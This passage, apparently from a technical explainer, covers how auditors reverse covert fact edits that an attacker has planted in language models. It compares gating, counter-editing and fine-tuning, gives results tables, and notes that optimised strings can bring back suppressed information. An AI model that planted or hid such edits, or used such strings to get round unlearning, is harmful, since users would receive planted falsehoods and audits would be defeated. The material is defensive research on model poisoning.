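Their method decomposes the edited matrix and selects the 256 largest components for GPT2-XL, or the 512 largest for larger models. It multiplies each entry of these components' vectors uᵢ and vᵢ by a gate, a trainable number between 0 and 1. It then rescales each vector to its original length, rebuilds the components and adds back the rest of the matrix.

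Because of the rescaling, the gates mainly rotate components instead of shrinking them. Suppose uᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and its gates are 1 and 0.25. The gated vector is (0.6, 0.2), which becomes about (0.95, 0.32) after rescaling. The component now points mostly along the first coordinate but is as large as before. Gates that all have the same value, such as the starting value of 0.9, leave the matrix unchanged.

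To train the gates, Jiang and colleagues use the edited model without these components as a reference model. The loss is

L = λ₁ · KL(reference, repaired) + λ₂ · average of ‖(W_edited − W_repaired) x‖².

The first term moves the repaired model's next-token probabilities towards those of the reference model. In the second term, x stands for the keys at all prompt tokens except the subject's last one. This term discourages changes at those tokens because the edit acts mainly at the subject's last token.

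Neither term includes the edits that should stay, but the second is essential to preserving them. Without it, the share of other edits that survived fell from 74% to 23% for ROME edits from CounterFact in GPT2-XL. Jiang and colleagues set λ₂ between 1 and 10,000, depending on the data set and the number of facts to reverse, but an auditor would have to choose it without a benchmark.

For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the procedure repairs one layer at a time, from the last edited layer to the first. The auditor must know which layers were edited and have a prompt for each fact, but doesn't need the original answers or weights.

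### Counter-edits and what they leave behind

An auditor who knows which fact is wrong can also edit it again. If an attacker edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the auditor can edit it back to Paris. This requires the subject, a prompt and usually the correct answer, but not the original weights.

A counter-edit doesn't restore the original matrix, even in the most favourable case. Suppose the auditor also uses ROME, in the same layer and with the same key and covariance matrix C. Both edits then have the same row vector aᵀ. If v₂ is the value that the auditor computes for Paris, the matrix after both edits is

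W + (v₂ − W k*) aᵀ.

The attacker's residual cancels out, but the result still differs from the original matrix by a rank-one term unless v₂ equals W k*, the value the original returned for k*.

In the toy case, the edit changed the original matrix from [3 0; 0 1] to [3 0; 0 −9]. ROME tends to overshoot, so the auditor might get v₂ = (0, 9), which makes the matrix [3 0; 0 9]. The model answers Paris again, but the signal is nine times as strong as the original, so "Paris" may also appear in answers to other questions about the tower.

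If the auditor's row vector differs from the attacker's, the two edits don't cancel completely. Suppose the auditor's is (0.2, 1) and the counter-edit restores the subject's original value exactly. The matrix becomes [3 0; 2 1]. The Eiffel Tower's output is correct again, but the unrelated key (1, 0) now gives (3, 2) instead of (3, 0). In such cases the difference from the original matrix can have rank two, so a later auditor with the original weights would find signs of editing.

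Jiang and colleagues counter-edit without needing the correct answer. They run AlphaEdit on the layers that the first edit changed, with the reference model's next-token probabilities as the target. This should also reduce the excessive confidence, because the target is a distribution rather than a single word. In most settings, it worked better than counter-editing with the method used for the original edit.

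### Gates and counter-edits compared

Jiang and colleagues reversed 50 edits from each set of 100. The table gives their results on paraphrased CounterFact prompts. The first number in each cell is the percentage of the 50 remaining edits for which the repaired model's next token still matches the edited model's. The second is the percentage of the 50 reversed edits for which the repaired model's next token matches the original model's.

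| Edits made with | Repair | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Gates | 74 / 96 | 89 / 81 | 75 / 86 | 84 / 76 |
| ROME | Counter-edit | 85 / 85 | 95 / 76 | 83 / 87 | 91 / 76 |
| SimIE | Gates | 73 / 98 | 85 / 78 | 70 / 82 | 80 / 74 |
| SimIE | Counter-edit | 90 / 84 | 97 / 81 | 86 / 89 | 91 / 74 |
| MEMIT | Gates | 84 / 82 | 58 / 40 | 55 / 59 | 55 / 59 |
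| MEMIT | Counter-edit | 90 / 79 | 94 / 41 | 80 / 54 | 77 / 59 |
| AlphaEdit | Gates | 84 / 84 | 61 / 40 | 54 / 59 | 57 / 50 |
| AlphaEdit | Counter-edit | 96 / 81 | 91 / 42 | 68 / 60 | 79 / 51 |

The counter-edit keeps more of the other edits in every row. The gates restore clearly more original answers only for ROME and SimIE in GPT2-XL. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern for ROME, where the gates keep 90% of the other edits and restore 84% of the original answers, compared with 94% and 81% for the counter-edit. Each figure averages two runs of 50 facts, so differences of a few points mean little.

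Neither repair achieves much for MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J. Before repair, the edited models agreed with the original model on 35 to 36% of the prompts, and the repairs raised this to at most 42%. The reference model reached only 40%, which limits any repair that uses it as a target.

On zsRE, the gates usually keep more of the other edits. For ROME, they kept 77% in GPT2-XL, against 47% for the counter-edit, 76% against 48% in Llama 2, and 93% against 77% in Mistral. Both repairs restored at least 95% of the selected answers in these models. The exceptions were MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, where the counter-edit again kept more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repeated editing does more damage when several facts share a subject. This fits the ROME formula, since such facts have almost the same key.

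An auditor who has found one planted falsehood needs to reverse only that edit. In this setting, the counter-edit kept 96 to 99% of the other edits in GPT-J and Llama 2 on CounterFact, while the gates kept 56 to 93%. The counter-edit therefore looks like the better choice for reversing a single edit, and it is also simpler.

The gates and the counter-edit both become less reliable after 1,000 edits. With SimIE in GPT2-XL on CounterFact, the gates restored 92% of 50 selected answers but kept 36% of the other edits. The counter-edit restored 78% of the selected answers and kept 75% of the other edits. With MEMIT in Llama 3, the counter-edit restored none of the selected answers.

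A repair may also work on the auditor's wording of a prompt but fail on the editor's. Jiang and colleagues trained the gates on paraphrases and then tested them on the original editing prompts. For ROME edits from CounterFact, agreement with the original model fell from 96% on the paraphrases to 59% on the editing prompts in GPT2-XL, from 84% to 49% in Mistral, and from 76% to 46% in Llama 3. The gates still helped, because without them the edited models agreed with the originals on at most 5% of the editing prompts. Since auditors don't know the editor's wording, they should test a repair on many phrasings that weren't used to make it.

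### What further training does to an edit

Many people fine-tune a downloaded model before they use it. Whether fine-tuning removes a hidden edit matters to them, even if they don't suspect one, and equally to a publisher who wants corrections to last. Holmov and colleagues cite *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) as research on this question. Its subtitle describes the coexistence of editing and adaptation as "fragile".

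Fine-tuning on unrelated text should leave much of a ROME edit intact in the edited matrix. Training on a token with key x changes that matrix by a column vector times xᵀ. The effect on the edited subject, whose key is k*, is proportional to xᵀk*, which is small if the training text has little in common with the subject.

The edit also has a margin that further training must overcome. In the toy matrix [3 0; 0 −9], training has to raise the last entry from −9 to above zero before the output stops pointing towards Rome. If editing stops as soon as the new object becomes the top answer, the margin is smaller and the edit should fade sooner.

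Training can also weaken an edit without touching the edited matrix. Changes in earlier layers alter the subject's key, and changes in later layers alter how the model uses the edited value. For example, a LoRA adapter that changes only attention weights leaves the edited matrix unchanged but may still affect how the matrix's output reaches the end of the prompt. Whether an edit survives therefore probably depends on the editing method, which layers the training changes and whether the training text mentions the subject.

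To measure how well edits survive their own fine-tuning, users can plant a few hundred known edits in a copy of the model, fine-tune it as planned and count how many edited answers remain. The result would apply best to hidden edits made with the same method.

Targeted training is more promising than waiting for unrelated training to remove the edit. Training on varied correct statements about the subject works much like a counter-edit and requires the same knowledge. Training only against the false answer is riskier, because it may hide the answer without removing it. In a related experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to forget information about 50 subjects, one at a time, by increasing its loss on text about them. For 26 of the subjects, they found prompts that the model refused to answer until they added an optimised string of characters, which brought the information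 back. An auditor who suppresses "Rome" in this way might leave the edit available to anyone who finds a suitable prompt.

### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ most in how much the auditor has to know about the edit.

| Remedy | Knowledge of the edited fact | Edited layer | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting components | None | Yes | A choice of how many components to cut |
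| Shared mask | None | Yes | The original model and 1,000 to 3,000 training edits, or a ready-made mask |
| Gates | A prompt | Yes | A reference model, made by cutting components |
| Counter-edit to a known answer | A prompt and the correct answer | Preferably | An editing method that works on the model |
| Counter-edit to the reference model's answer | A prompt | Yes | A reference model, made by cutting components |
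| Training on the correct fact | The subject and the correct answer | No | Varied training text |

For a public fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, the auditor can look up the correct answer and doesn't need a reference model. A counter-edit to that answer may not exactly reverse the edit, because the original model may have been wrong or known nothing about the subject. The correct answer is preferable if the goal is a truthful model, but an auditor reconstructing what the publisher changed needs the original model's answer.
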